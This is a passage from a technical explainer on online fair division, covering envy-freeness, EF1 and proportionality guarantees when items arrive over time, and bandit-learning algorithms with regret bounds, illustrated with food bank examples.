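This result means that a food bank that wants a guarantee for every possible sequence of deliveries must choose between sending food where people want it most and keeping envy small, but it can do both if it can assume that deliveries follow a stable pattern.

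### Random draws

Suppose that every item's value to every agent is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The allocator can give each item to whoever values it most, as in the offline results for random values. With two agents and 10,000 items, each agent values its own bundle at about 3,333 and the other's at about 1,667. That difference varies by only about 55 between runs, so envy is practically impossible.

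That rule fails when one agent's values tend to be higher, as when every item is worth 1 to Ana and ½ to Ben. Zeng and Psomas therefore use the probability distribution, which they assume the allocator knows, to decide in advance how to share each type of item. Suppose Ana and Ben run food pantries, and each delivery is fruit or rice with equal probability:

| | Fruit | Rice |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.2 |
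| Ben | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Treating the two types as divisible goods and maximizing Nash welfare gives Ana five sixths of the fruit and Ben everything else. The allocator can follow this plan as crates arrive by giving each crate of fruit to Ana with probability 5/6 and everything else to Ben. No trade could help both, because Ana would give up at most 0.2 crates of fruit for a crate of rice, and Ben would want at least 0.67 crates of fruit in exchange for one.

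But under this plan, Ben values both bundles at exactly 0.25 per delivery on average, so after 10,000 deliveries he has about an even chance of envying Ana, typically by tens of units. Reducing Ana's share of the fruit to 80% solves this. Ben then values his own bundle at 0.26 per delivery on average and Ana's at 0.24, so after 10,000 deliveries he should value his own by 200 more, with a standard deviation of about 51. The chance that he envies Ana is less than one in 10,000. Ana is in no danger of envying him, and the allocation is still efficient.

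Such an adjustment isn't always possible. If Ana and Ben have the same values, making one of them strictly happier with their own share makes the other envious. Zeng and Psomas proved that an efficient plan always exists in which, for any two agents, either each strictly prefers their own share, or an agent who is indifferent between the two shares has the same share as the other and values the items in it in the same proportions. In the latter case, the allocator can give each shared item to whichever of these agents has the least so far, and the identical-values rule keeps them EF1 with respect to each other.

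The result is always Pareto efficient. For each pair of agents, either the first envies the second by at most one item, or the probability that the first doesn't envy the second tends to 1 as the number of items grows. Neither guarantee can hold in every case. If each item is always worth 1 to both agents and the number of items is odd, one agent must envy the other. And no rule can always be EF1, because the distribution may include both the items from the three-item counterexample and worthless items, in which case a sequence that violates EF1 always has some chance of arriving.

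The theorem also assumes that the distribution stays the same as the number of items grows, so it doesn't give the number of items that is enough for a particular distribution. Halpern and colleagues removed this condition for the simplest case, in which every value is an independent draw from one distribution. The allocator gives each item to whoever values it most until roughly $\sqrt{T}\log T$ of the $T$ items are left, or about 900 out of 10,000. It then favours the agents whom others envy least, as long as they haven't already received many more of these late items than the rest. The chance that envy exceeds $c + 1$ at the end is at most on the order of $T^{-c/2}$, whatever the distribution.

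Real deliveries are rarely this regular. A food bank gets more fruit in summer and more tins in December, and one supermarket's overstock can produce a week of identical crates. *Fair and Efficient Online Allocations* (Benadè, Kazachkov and colleagues, 2023), the journal version of these results, allows agents' values for the same item to be correlated in any way, but still requires each item to be an independent draw from the same distribution. If the mix of deliveries changed, the plan for fruit and rice would still be efficient, but it might no longer be fair. If nine tenths of the deliveries were fruit, Ana would get 80% of the fruit, and Ben would value her bundle at 0.43 per delivery and his own at 0.15.

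## Recovering EF1 with forecasts, delays or reallocation

In the three-item example that defeats every online rule, EF1 fails because of who gets the first item. Suppose Ana values the items at 1, 10 and 2, and Ben values them at 1, 0.1 and 1. If Ben gets items 1 and 3 and Ana gets item 2, the allocation is EF1 at every step, and nobody envies anybody at the end. But both value item 1 at 1, so an allocator who can't see ahead may give it to Ana. The allocator could avoid this mistake by knowing what comes next or by waiting for item 2 before handing out item 1, and could correct it by taking item 1 back.

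### Knowing the whole sequence

A university that orders laboratory equipment may know what will arrive and when. If only the final allocation matters, it can then use any offline procedure. A harder goal is for the bundles held so far to satisfy EF1 after every item. Elkind, Lam and colleagues (2024) call this temporal EF1 in *Temporal Fair Division of Indivisible Items*.

With two agents and additive values, an allocator who knows the sequence can always achieve it. He, Procaccia and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving a Fairer Future by Changing the Past*, gave a method that amounts to the following:

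1. Go through the sequence on paper, putting items on two piles without deciding who owns which pile. Put each new item on the pile that both agents value less.
2. As soon as the agents can each have a pile without envying the other, assign the piles that way and start two new ones.
3. At the end of the sequence, assign any remaining piles either way. Then hand out the actual items according to this plan.

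Until step 2 applies, both agents value the same pile less. Each pile was the less valuable one just before it received its last item, so without that item neither agent values it more than the other pile. The current piles are therefore EF1 whichever agent gets which. The earlier piles caused no envy, so adding the current ones keeps the whole allocation EF1.

In the example, item 1 starts one pile and item 2 the other. Ana prefers the pile with item 2 and Ben the one with item 1, so they each take their favourite, and item 3 can go to either. Without foresight, the allocator can't use this method, because item 1 needs an owner before anybody knows who will get its pile.

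With three agents, even complete knowledge may not be enough. If Ana already envies Ben, he can't receive an item that she values at least as much as everything he has. Removing one item would still leave him with at least as much as the bundle she envied. He and colleagues used this to construct a sequence of 23 items for which no allocation is EF1 after every item. Elkind and colleagues explain it in three stages:

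- After items 1 to 7, agent 2 can't envy anyone, and agent 3 can't envy agent 1.
- By item 16, one of the others must envy agent 2.
- Agent 2 then has to miss items 17 and 20, and gets one of items 18 and 19 and one of items 21 and 22. This leaves agent 2 envying both others while one of them still envies agent 2. Everyone now has somebody who envies them, and nobody can take item 23.

Elkind and colleagues also proved that, for three or more agents, it is NP-hard to decide whether a given sequence has an allocation that is EF1 after every item. The sequence in their proof starts with items that are computationally hard to split evenly, followed by a version of this counterexample. The allocator can keep the allocation EF1 throughout the counterexample only if it has split the earlier items exactly evenly.

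For any number of agents, they found several kinds of sequence that always work:

- There are only two types of item, such as identical crates of fruit and identical crates of rice. The fruit goes round the agents in a fixed order and the rice in the reverse order. One agent can then be behind another in only one of the two, and by only one crate.
- Each item has a common value, but some agents have no use for it. It goes to whichever of the agents who value it has the least valuable bundle.
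- Each agent's values rise to a peak and then fall, as with emergency supplies around the time of a storm. The peak can be at a different item for each agent.
- All the items arrive in two batches. Round robin allocates the first, and round robin in reverse order allocates the second.

The first two rules don't need foresight. *Temporal Fair Division of Indivisible Mixed Manna* (Choi, Li and Teh, 2026) extends the first rule to k types of item, which may be goods for some agents and chores for others. Removing at most k/2 items, rounded up, then ends any envy. *Temporal Fair Division of Indivisible Goods with Scheduling* (Choi and Li, 2026) describes related work by Cookson and colleagues, who want each day's allocation to be fair as well as the running total. If the same items arrive every day, each day's allocation can be EF1 for any values that fit people's rankings of the items, while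 the overall allocation at the end is PROP1.

Foresight doesn't remove the conflict with efficiency either. Suppose two crates of fruit arrive, followed by two of rice. Ana values a crate of fruit at 2 and a crate of rice at 3, and Ben values fruit at 3 and rice at 2. Once the fruit has arrived, EF1 requires each to have one crate of it. If Ana then got both crates of rice, Ben would have 3 and would value her bundle at 4 even without the fruit, which violates EF1. Giving Ben both would violate it by a wider margin, so each must get one crate of rice, which leaves both with 5. If Ben had all the fruit and Ana all the rice, they would both have 6.

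### What foresight still buys three or more agents

Chen (2026), in *Temporal Fair Division*, found an allocation of goods that is exactly PROP1 after every item and gives each agent at least 1/(n − 1) of what EF1 requires. For three agents, that is half. The proof for PROP1 starts with some bookkeeping for each agent:

1. Make the first n items the agent's active set. Subtract the smallest value in the set from all n values, and record it as a charge.
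2. When a new item arrives, let it replace an active item whose remaining value is zero. Subtract the smallest remaining value from all n again, and record that charge too.

Suppose there are three agents, and one of them values five items at 4, 1, 3, 2 and 1. The first charge is 1, which reduces the first three values to 3, 0 and 2. The fourth item replaces the second, giving 3, 2 and 2, and the next charge is 2, which leaves 1, 0 and 0. The fifth item replaces the third, giving 1, 0 and 1, so the smallest value is 0. The charges add up to 3.

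If an agent's bundle includes an item from every active set, the bundle is worth at least D + L, where D is the total charge and L is the value remaining on the agent's own items. All the items together are worth nD plus all the remaining value. Let x be the agent's value for the best item outside the bundle. At most n − 1 items have any value left, and each one outside the bundle has at most x left, so the total is at most nD + L + (n − 1)x. A proportional share is 1/n of the total, which is at most D + L + x, so the bundle plus the best outside item is worth at least a proportional share.

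The allocator plans backwards from the last item so that every bundle contains an item from every active set. Each agent is represented by a different item from their current active set. When the allocator reaches the item that represents Ana, it gives her that item and picks a new representative from her previous active set. That set has n items, and at most n − 1 of them represent other agents, so one is always free.

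The guarantees are weaker for chores. Chen proved that PROP1 can always be maintained after every chore, but that with three or more agents, no constant-factor approximation of EF1 can always be maintained. The counterexample for three agents has only nine chores.

### Taking items back

He and colleagues also counted how many times an allocator must reassign items to keep the allocation EF1 after each item arrives. Their setting suits departments that share microscopes better than food banks, whose clients may already have eaten the food they received.

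Without foresight, their method for two agents keeps a second allocation on paper, in which items can be split and nobody envies anybody. It splits each new item in half. If two items are now split, the agents trade shares, without loss to either, until at most one is. Whoever has the larger share of the split item on paper holds the actual item. The other agent had at most half of it on paper, so they lose at most half its value. Without the item, the holder's bundle falls short of its paper version by at least as much, so the other agent doesn't envy what remains.

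In the three-item example, Ana and Ben each start with half of item 1 on paper. Suppose the allocator breaks the tie by giving Ana the actual item. When item 2 arrives, Ana trades her half of item 1 for part of Ben's half of item 2. Ben now owns all of item 1 on paper, so the allocator moves it from Ana to him. Ana owns most of item 2, so she receives it. A similar trade gives item 3 to Ben, and they reach the envy-free allocation after one reallocation.

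Only the split item can move when a new one arrives, so T items require at most T reallocations. He and colleagues showed that some sequences require at least T/6, rounded down. In these sequences, items come in pairs. The first item of each pair is worth 1 to both agents, and the second is worth 1 to whoever got the first and ¼ to the other. EF1 forces the allocator to give each agent one item from each pair, which adds ¾ to the envy of the agent who gets the second item. After three pairs, one agent has had the second item at least twice and envies the other by about 1.5. No item is worth more than 1, so removing one can't eliminate that envy. Each group of six items is worth 14 times as much as the previous group, so earlier items barely matter, and the allocator has to move at least one item in every group. In the worst case, 10,000 items therefore require between 1,666 and 10,000 reallocations,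 whereas an allocator with foresight needs none.

With three or more agents, the number of reallocations needed can grow in proportion to T even with foresight. Without foresight, He and colleagues' best method divides the items into a main pile and a side pile, and allocates the two by round robin in opposite orders. It merges the side pile into the main one every √T items. This takes at most $2T^{3/2}$ reallocations, which for 10,000 items is 2 million, or 200 per arrival. They conjecture that a number proportional to T would be enough.

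### Forecasting totals

An allocator who can't predict each delivery may still be able to estimate how much will arrive over a year. Neoh, Peters and Teh (2026), in *Online Fair Division with Additional Information*, showed that for two agents, knowing each agent's total value for all the items in advance is enough to produce an allocation that is EF1 once every item has arrived, though not necessarily before then.

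With two agents, EF1 again means a bundle worth at least (V − x)/2, with x now the value of the best item in the other's bundle. The allocator knows the total V, so it can tell when an agent has reached this level:

1. When an item arrives, check whether each agent would have at least (V − x)/2 if the other agent got it. An agent who would is "safe" and stops competing for items.
2. If both are still competing, give the item to the one for whom it is a larger share of V. If only one is competing, that agent gets it.
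3. Once both are safe, give everything that remains to either of them.

A safe agent stays safe, because V already includes all future items, the agent's bundle never shrinks and x never falls. Suppose Ana is never declared safe, and let g be the last item Ben received. He was still competing when he received it, so he valued his earlier items plus half of g at less than half his total. Each item he received made up at least as large a share of his total as of Ana's, so Ana also values his earlier items plus half of g at less than half of V. Her own bundle is then worth more than (V − v(g))/2 to her, so she does not envy Ben once g is removed from his bundle.

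In the three-item example, Ana's values total 13 and Ben's total 2.1. Item 1 is 8% of Ana's total and 48% of Ben's, so Ben gets it. When item 2 arrives, Ben already has (2.1 − 0.1)/2 = 1 and is safe, so Ana gets the other two items. Ben values those two at 1.1 together, or 0.1 without item 3.

An allocation can be fair at the end but unfair along the way. Suppose Ana values the first five of ten items at 11 each and the last five at 9 each, while Ben values every item at 10. If Ana gets the first five and Ben the last five, neither envies the other once all ten have arrived, but Ben has nothing until the sixth item arrives.

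The totals don't have to be exact. If the allocator knows only that Ana's total is between 90 and 100, it can run the method with 90. At the end, after one item is removed, her envy is at most 10, the width of the range. With three or more agents, a generalization of the method guarantees PROP1, or 90% of it with the same uncertainty, but Neoh and colleagues proved that knowing the totals isn't enough to guarantee any positive fraction of EF1.

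### Forecasting how often each value will occur

A more detailed forecast lists all the values each agent will have, but not their order or which values belong to the same item. For example, the allocator might know that Ana's values for three items will be 7, 4 and 1, and Ben's will be 6, 5 and 1. Neoh and colleagues first pretend that both agents rank the items in the same order and divide these imaginary items fairly. If Ana gets the first and third and Ben gets the second, the picking order is Ana, Ben, Ana.

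When an actual item arrives, the allocator simulates the remaining picks, using the values still on each agent's list for the items to come. Suppose the first item is worth 4 to Ana and 6 to Ben. In the simulation, Ana picks the item she expects to value at 7 and Ben then picks the new item, so the allocator gives it to him. Ana gets the other two items. She ends up with 8, the same as in the imaginary division, and Ben ends up with 6, up from 5. Neither envies the other.

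This method always gives each agent at least as much as the imaginary division, and for two agents it can achieve EFX. With more agents, the forecast's blind spot matters more, because how much Ana envies Ben depends on which of her valuable items he also wants. In *Online Fair Division with Frequency Predictions* (2026), Neoh and Teh worked out for which numbers of agents any fraction of EF1 is possible. The table shows the fraction of EF1 that each kind of information is known to guarantee for goods:

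| Known in advance | 2 agents | 3 agents | 4 agents | 5 or more agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | None | None | None |
| Each agent's total, EF1 at the end | 1 | None | None | None |
| Each agent's list of values, EF1 at the end | 1 | 1/2 | 0.382 | None |
| The whole sequence, EF1 after every item | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/(n − 1) |

"None" means that no positive fraction is possible. The other fractions below 1 may not be the best achievable. With five agents, the impossibility needs only six items and identical lists, so more accurate counting won't help, because the allocator still wouldn't know who will want the same things. With five agents, the picking method still guarantees each agent at least a quarter of the value of any other bundle after the removal of that bundle's best three items.

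### When a learned forecast is wrong

Neoh and Teh also studied errors in the lists. They measured the effect using a relaxed form of EFX, which an agent's bundle satisfies if the remaining items could be divided among the others so that the agent would have no EFX complaint. If the forecast values are up to 1% too low, the best methods lose about 2% of this guarantee, however many agents there are. If they are up to 1% too high, the loss is about 2(n − 1)%, or 8% for five agents. If values can be overestimated by half and there are three or more agents, no method that fully meets the standard under correct forecasts can guarantee any positive fraction of it. Overestimates are probably worse because the allocator may pass over an agent now in expectation of a valuable item that never comes.

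A machine learning model might instead predict each agent's value for each delivery. *Online EFX Allocations with Predictions* (Melissourgos and Protopapas, 2025) scales each agent's values to sum to 1 and measures error as half the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and actual values. If the predicted values are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the actual values are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the error is 0.1 and the accuracy is 90%.

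They found that an allocator who follows the forecast and ignores the actual values needs an accuracy of at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{(2n-1)(1+\alpha)}$$

to guarantee a fraction α of EFX. Half of EFX takes 89% accuracy for two agents and 98% for ten. Ignoring the forecast and knowing only the totals is no better, because it guarantees no fraction of EFX unless the agents have identical values. Using both helps less than one might hope. For two agents, guaranteeing 90% of EFX takes an accuracy of at least 97.5% with any method, while following the forecast blindly takes 98.2%. Exact EFX needs a perfect forecast. These figures are for EFX, so EF1 may tolerate larger errors, but they suggest that a forecast has to be very good before an allocator can promise much on the strength of it.

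### Looking ahead and holding items back

Seeing the next few items is a less demanding form of foresight, but it guarantees very little. Amanatidis, Giaconi and colleagues (2026), in *Online Fair Division Meets Reordering Buffers*, consider two agents who both value the first items at 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. If one agent gets two in a row, the other is left with about a tenth of what EF1 requires. The allocator therefore has to alternate, so choosing who gets item 1 determines who gets every item in view. The adversary can then choose the three items just out of view to force a failure, so an allocator who always sees the next 100 items can fail on a sequence of 104. Replacing 10 with a larger number can make the failure arbitrarily bad.

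Storing a few items is much more useful. Suppose Ana's and Ben's pantries rate every crate with a whole number from 1 to 5, and the food bank has room for five crates. When a sixth arrives, at least two of the six have the same rating from Ana's pantry. Ben's pantry takes whichever of those two it prefers and Ana's gets the remaining one, so neither pantry envies the other. Repeating this keeps the allocation envy-free after every pair. At the end, an EF1 division of the crates still in storage makes the whole allocation EF1.

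Amanatidis and colleagues generalize this to n agents who each use at most k different values. Room for (n − 1)k items is enough to keep the allocation EF1 after every item, however many items arrive. For ten pantries using a five-point scale, that is 45 crates. No smaller storage space always works if the food bank can hand out several crates at once. If it hands them out one at a time, the space needed still grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{k}$. Pantries that value crates by their exact weight may never use the same number twice, so k can grow with the number of crates. For arbitrary values, the guarantee weakens as the ratio between an agent's largest and smallest nonzero values grows.

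Storage also fails if the food spoils. Choi and Li therefore limit how long each item can wait instead of how many items can wait at once. When the same items arrive in every round, a window of n/2 rounds is enough for EF1 after every round. With ten pantries and identical weekly deliveries, that is five weeks, which is fine for tins but not for milk. When deliveries vary, the known guarantee needs a window of half of all the rounds, which in effect splits the sequence into two batches. Even with delays, it can be impossible to achieve EFX after every round, including when everyone has the same values.

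### Adding up envy over time

An allocator who can't keep the allocation EF1 after every item can still try to keep envy small and brief. Goldberg and colleagues measure the largest envy between any two agents after each item and sum it over the whole sequence, so the total depends on both how large envy is and how long it lasts.

In the main example, two people agree on the value of every item. Suppose 100 small items worth 0.99 each arrive first, followed by one worth 100. If one person gets all the small items and the other gets the large one, they end up with 99 and 100. The final envy is only 1, the smallest possible, but the second person envies the first after each of the 100 small items, and envy summed over all arrivals is 5,000.5. If they alternate instead, envy never exceeds 0.99 until the last item, when it jumps to 100, but the sum is only 149.5. The alternating allocation is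 also EF1 after every item, while the first allocation fails EF1 after the second.

Whether 149.5 is better depends on what happens after the last item. The total stops there, so an envy of 100 at the end counts as lasting one round. That may be reasonable for crates of food when deliveries are about to resume. But if the items are houses, the loser will live with the difference for years, and the patient allocation that ends at 99 and 100 looks much fairer.

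Minimizing the total requires knowing all the values in advance and is also computationally hard. Even if everyone has the same values, or values every item at 0 or 1, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a total within any constant factor of the smallest possible unless P = NP. For a fixed number of agents and small whole-number values, Goldberg and colleagues found an exact polynomial-time method.

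An allocator who has all the items in storage can also choose the order in which to release them, which can greatly affect the total. In the example, releasing the large item first would make the total at least 5,100.5, because the gap closes only gradually even if the other person gets every small item. With identical values, a simple greedy method that chooses both the order and the recipients gets within a factor of n/(n − 1) of the smallest possible total for three or more agents, and within 3/2 for two.

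## Allocating arriving items while learning their values

Almost every online rule described so far requires knowing what an arriving item is worth to each agent. A food bank that has just started supplying a new pantry doesn't know this. It can see that a crate contains rice, but it learns how much the pantry's visitors want rice only by sending some. It never learns what the same crate would have been worth to another pantry.

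### Learning by giving

Under bandit feedback, the allocator learns an agent's value for an item only by giving that item to that agent. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces several machines with unknown average payouts, and each pull reveals a payout from that machine only. Pulling a machine to learn about it is exploration, and pulling the one that looks best so far is exploitation. The gambler's regret is how much less they win on average than they would by always pulling the best machine.

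Payouts vary from pull to pull, so the gambler can only estimate the averages. If the payouts have a standard deviation of 1, the average of N pulls is typically off by about $1/\sqrt{N}$. A confidence interval extends a few times this distance on either side of the estimate, so it almost certainly contains the true average. At four times the typical error, the interval is ±0.4 after 100 pulls and ±0.08 after 2,500.

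The gambler can use these intervals in two standard ways. Under explore-then-commit, the gambler pulls every machine equally often for a while and then sticks with the one that looks best. Under the upper confidence bound method, the gambler always pulls the machine whose interval has the highest upper end. The gambler earns well if that machine is good, and otherwise its interval shrinks and the gambler soon moves on.

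With the upper confidence bound method, regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, where T is the number of pulls. To see why, suppose two machines' average payouts differ by δ. Noticing the difference takes about $1/\delta^2$ pulls of the worse machine, each of which adds δ to the regret, for a total of about $1/\delta$. If the gambler never notices, the regret is at most Tδ. The hardest case for the gambler is when these two amounts are equal, which happens at $\delta = 1/\sqrt{T}$. Both are then $\sqrt{T}$, or 1,000 for a million pulls.

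### A lottery for every delivery

*Honor Among Bandits* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2024) applies these ideas to fair division. Items arrive one at a time, each equally likely to be any of m types. The allocator sees the item's type and must immediately give the item to one of n agents. Agent i's values for items of type k vary around an average, $\mu_{ik}$, which the allocator doesn't know. Each pair of an agent and a type is therefore like a slot machine, which the allocator plays by giving that agent an item of that type.

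Before each item arrives, the allocator chooses a lottery, in which $X_{ik}$ is the probability that agent i gets the item if it is of type k. The lottery is envy-free in expectation if every pair of agents i and j satisfies

$$\sum_k X_{ik}\,\mu_{ik} \;\ge\; \sum_k X_{jk}\,\mu_{ik}.$$

In words, no agent would rather have another agent's chances. Procaccia and colleagues require that, with probability at least 1 − 1/T, this holds at every step. It can't be certain, because an unlucky run of values may mislead the allocator. Requiring it at every step, instead of only over the whole run, doesn't lower the expected value the allocator can achieve. If a rule's lotteries are fair only on average, the allocator can use the average lottery every time and get the same expected value.

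The allocator wants the fair lottery with the highest total value, summed over the agents. Unlike EF1, this goal requires comparing values between people, so doubling all of Ana's values can change which fair lottery has the highest total. Regret is the value lost over the whole run compared with an allocator who knows the averages from the start and uses the best fair lottery.

Suppose Ana and Ben run two pantries, each delivery is equally likely to be fruit or rice, and their average values are as follows:

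| | Fruit | Rice |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 3 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 |

Giving everything to Ana would produce the highest average total, 2.5 per delivery, but Ben would envy her. The best fair lottery gives Ana all the rice and Ben all the fruit, for a total of 2 per delivery. Ana values her share at 3 and Ben's at 2, and Ben values the two shares equally. Tossing a coin for every crate is also fair, but the total is only 1.75.

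### Explore, then commit

Procaccia and colleagues' algorithm has four steps:

1. Give each of the first $T^{2/3}$ items to an agent chosen uniformly at random.
2. For each agent and type, average the values observed so far and calculate a confidence interval.
3. Consider only the lotteries that would be envy-free in expectation for every set of averages within the intervals. Of these, choose the one with the highest estimated total value.
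4. Use this lottery for all the remaining items.

Step 3 is a linear program, meaning its goal and constraints are weighted sums of the unknown shares. It has infinitely many constraints, one for each possible set of averages. Only the most extreme averages matter, but their number grows exponentially with the numbers of agents and types. The ellipsoid method can still solve the program efficiently because it only requires a fast way to check whether a proposed lottery breaks any constraint, and such a check exists.

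For a million deliveries, the algorithm explores for 10,000, so it samples each pantry's value for each type about 2,500 times. Suppose the values have a standard deviation of 1, the estimates are exactly right, and the intervals are ±0.08. Fruit might then be worth only 0.92 to Ben and rice 1.08, so he might envy Ana if he got only fruit. The algorithm therefore also gives him 7.4% of the rice, which would make his share worth exactly as much to him as Ana's even at those extreme values.

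Each crate of rice that goes to Ben instead of Ana lowers the total value by 2, so this precaution loses 0.074 per delivery, or about 73,000 over the remaining 990,000 deliveries. Exploration loses 0.25 per delivery, or 2,500. The total regret is about 76,000, just under 4% of the two million that the best fair lottery would achieve.

Exploring for 60,000 deliveries would have given a lower total regret here, about 45,000. The choice of $T^{2/3}$ only gets the rate of growth right. Exploring for E deliveries adds regret proportional to E. The intervals then have a width proportional to $1/\sqrt{E}$, so caution adds regret proportional to $T/\sqrt{E}$. These two amounts grow at the same rate when E is proportional to $T^{2/3}$, and the total regret is then also of order $T^{2/3}$, apart from logarithmic factors.

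The intervals in the paper are wider than those in this example because the proof requires a very small chance of error. For a million deliveries they would be about ±0.23. The coin toss is the only lottery that is fair for all averages within them, so the algorithm would toss a coin for every crate and its regret would be 250,000. The algorithm would need about six million deliveries before it could do better than a coin toss.

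### Equal treatment and slack

Giving everyone the same chances is envy-free whatever the averages are, so step 3 always has a solution and the allocator can explore without being unfair. But for the regret to be small, there must also be a lottery that is almost as good as the best fair one and remains fair if the estimates are slightly wrong.

The best fair lottery may not work, because it can leave an agent indifferent between their own share and the other's, as it does Ben. Any error in the estimated values in the wrong direction would then cause envy. The solution is to give each agent some slack, so that they prefer their own share by a small margin. This is possible if Ana's and Ben's tastes differ, because each can have more of what they like relatively more. If both value rice and fruit in the same proportions, slack is impossible, just as it is when the allocator sees values on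 arrival. But when the proportions are the same, every fair lottery has the same total value, so giving both agents the same chances doesn't reduce that total.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that this works in general. For any small margin γ, some lottery gives each pair of agents either a slack of at least γ or identical shares, and loses at most a constant times γ in value.

The proof for proportionality is short. An agent's surplus is how much more their share is worth to them than 1/n of their total. If the total surplus is small, the allocator switches to equal shares, which loses exactly that total. Otherwise, agents put part of their shares into a common pot in proportion to their surplus, and the allocator divides the pot equally. In the example, Ana has some surplus and Ben has none. If she puts 14.8% of the rice into the pot, she gets half of it back and Ben gets the other half,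 which is the 7.4% from before. With two agents, proportionality and envy-freeness are the same condition, so the proof also covers envy-freeness for Ana and Ben.

Envy-freeness among three or more agents is much harder, because a change that helps one pair can upset another. The proof draws an arrow from i to j if i prefers their own share to j's by less than the required margin, and then repeatedly makes one of three changes:

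- If the members of a group with identical shares all prefer their own share by a comfortable margin, but some outsider barely prefers theirs to the group's, the group gives a little of its share to everyone else.
- If there is a circle of arrows, and someone has an arrow to some of its members but not all, everyone on the circle exchanges half their share for half of the next person's.
- If neither applies and the margins around the circle are tiny, everyone on it gets the average of their shares. This may cause some envy, which the algorithm then removes.

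This takes at most $n^3$ rounds, but the margin shrinks in each one. With three agents whose averages lie between 1 and 3, the proof covers only final margins below about $10^{-48}$. Narrowing the intervals that far would take more than $10^{140}$ deliveries. Procaccia and colleagues expect the true bound to be far better, and leave open whether regret can grow only polynomially with the number of agents.

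### Why the regret can't be lower

Suppose Ben values rice at either 1 or 1.01, and the allocator doesn't know which. If the value is 1, the best fair lottery gives him no rice. If it is 1.01, he would envy Ana unless he got about 0.5% of the rice.

The allocator can give him that 0.5% just in case. Over a million deliveries this is about 2,500 crates, and if he values rice at only 1, each crate wastes 2 units of value, about 5,000 in total. Alternatively, the allocator can find out what rice is worth to him. To detect a difference of 0.01, it must give him about 10,000 crates of rice. Each of these crates wastes at least 1, even if Ana gets a crate of fruit in return, so the total is at least 10,000.

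If the difference is δ instead of 0.01, caution leads to regret of about Tδ/2, and learning leads to regret of at least about $1/\delta^2$. Both are of the order of $T^{2/3}$ when $\delta = T^{-1/3}$, and Procaccia and colleagues use this to prove that no algorithm can do better, apart from logarithmic factors.

The gambler in front of the slot machines can do better because he loses almost nothing by testing a machine that is almost as good as the best one. But whether Ben envies Ana depends on how much he values items he shouldn't be getting, such as the rice, and giving him one to test this loses the full difference between Ana's value and his, however small the uncertainty.

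The proof that regret of this order is achievable also assumes that the averages lie between two known positive numbers. Suppose Ben values fruit at 1 and rice at 0.5 on average, while Ana has a use for one type about once in a trillion crates and no use for the other. After a million deliveries, the allocator will probably still have no idea which type Ana can use. Only a lottery with equal chances is fair whichever type it is. If it is rice, Ben could have had all the fruit, so the allocator loses 0.25 per delivery, and the regret grows in proportion to T.

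### Proportionality is easier to learn

*Improved Regret Bounds for Online Fair Division with Bandit Learning* (Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) showed that regret can grow as slowly as $\sqrt{T}$ if allocations must be proportional in expectation and each agent's average values add up to 1. This normalization gives everyone the same weight in the total value. It also rules out the example of Ben's rice, because if he valued rice more, he would have to value fruit less.

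To see why this helps, consider what the allocator has to know. With normalized values, proportionality requires

$$\sum_k X_{ik}\,\mu_{ik} \ge \frac{1}{n}.$$

The right-hand side is a known number, and the left-hand side depends only on agent i's values for the types they receive, so each delivery to agent i provides the information the constraint requires. Without normalization, the right-hand side would be 1/n of an unknown total that includes agent i's values for types they may never receive.

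Normalization doesn't do the same for envy-freeness, because envy depends on what agent i thinks of the other agents' items. Schiffer and Zhang prove that regret of order $T^{2/3}$ is then still unavoidable, using three agents and three types of item. Their averages, in units of 1/42, are:

| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 20 | 21 | 1 |
| Agent 2 | 19 | 19 | 4 |
| Agent 3 | 1 | 1 | 40 |

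The best envy-free lottery gives type 2 to agent 1, type 1 to agent 2 and type 3 to agent 3. Agent 2 is indifferent between types 1 and 2, so agent 2 would envy agent 1 if type 2 were worth slightly more to agent 2 and type 3 slightly less. But agent 2 never receives type 2 or type 3 under this lottery, so the allocator can't detect that difference without wasting items.

Proportionality requires only that agent 2 get 14 of their total value of 42. The best way to do this is to give agent 2 about 74% of type 1 and give agent 1 the rest of type 1 and all of type 2. This share depends on only one of agent 2's values, the 19 for type 1, and the allocator learns more about that value with every crate agent 2 receives. This difference from envy-freeness needs at least three agents, because with two, an agent who has at least half of a fixed total can't envy the other.

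The algorithm uses upper confidence bounds and solves two rounds of linear programs at each step. The first round finds the best lottery under the most optimistic values, considering only lotteries that are proportional for every plausible set of averages. This lottery may never test some combinations of agent and type that matter. So for each combination, the second round finds the lottery that gives that agent as much of that type as possible, while remaining proportional and losing little value compared with the first lottery. The algorithm then uses the average of all these lotteries. Its running time is exponential in the numbers of agents and types.

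Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the lowest achievable regret is:

| Requirement | Growth | A million items | A billion items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envy-freeness in expectation | $T^{2/3}$ | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Proportionality in expectation, any scale | $T^{2/3}$ | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Proportionality in expectation, normalized values | $\sqrt{T}$ | 1,000 | 32,000 |

The factors left out of these rates can matter more than the rates. Schiffer and Zhang's algorithm starts by assigning items at random for $\sqrt{T}\,(\log T)^2$ steps, which is about 191,000 out of a million. Explore-then-commit explores for $T^{2/3}$ steps, which is 10,000 out of a million, and its exploration phase is the longer of the two only when $T$ exceeds about $10^{20}$. Food banks handle far fewer deliveries. Procaccia and colleagues cite records of 1,760 donations to 277 organizations over five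 months. Exploring for $T^{2/3}$ steps would use about 146 of those donations, so at least 131 organizations, nearly half, would get nothing during exploration, and the allocator would learn almost nothing about the others.

### What is left of EF1

Envy-freeness in expectation compares agents' chances, as it does for lotteries over EF1 allocations. Here, though, the final bundles may not satisfy EF1, and in the hardest cases no rule can guarantee that they will.

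Suppose there is only one type of item, and each crate turns out to be worth either 2 or nothing to each pantry, with equal probability and independently. The allocator knows this, so it has nothing to learn about the averages. Now add Ana's envy of Ben to Ben's envy of Ana. Let $r_t$ be the value of crate t to the pantry that receives it and $u_t$ its value to the pantry that doesn't. The sum of the two envies is

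$$\sum_t u_t - \sum_t r_t,$$

because each pantry's envy is its value for the other's crates minus its value for its own. Whoever gets a crate, both values are 2 or 0 with equal probability, and the allocator can't see either of them before deciding. The allocator's choices therefore have no effect on how this sum is distributed.

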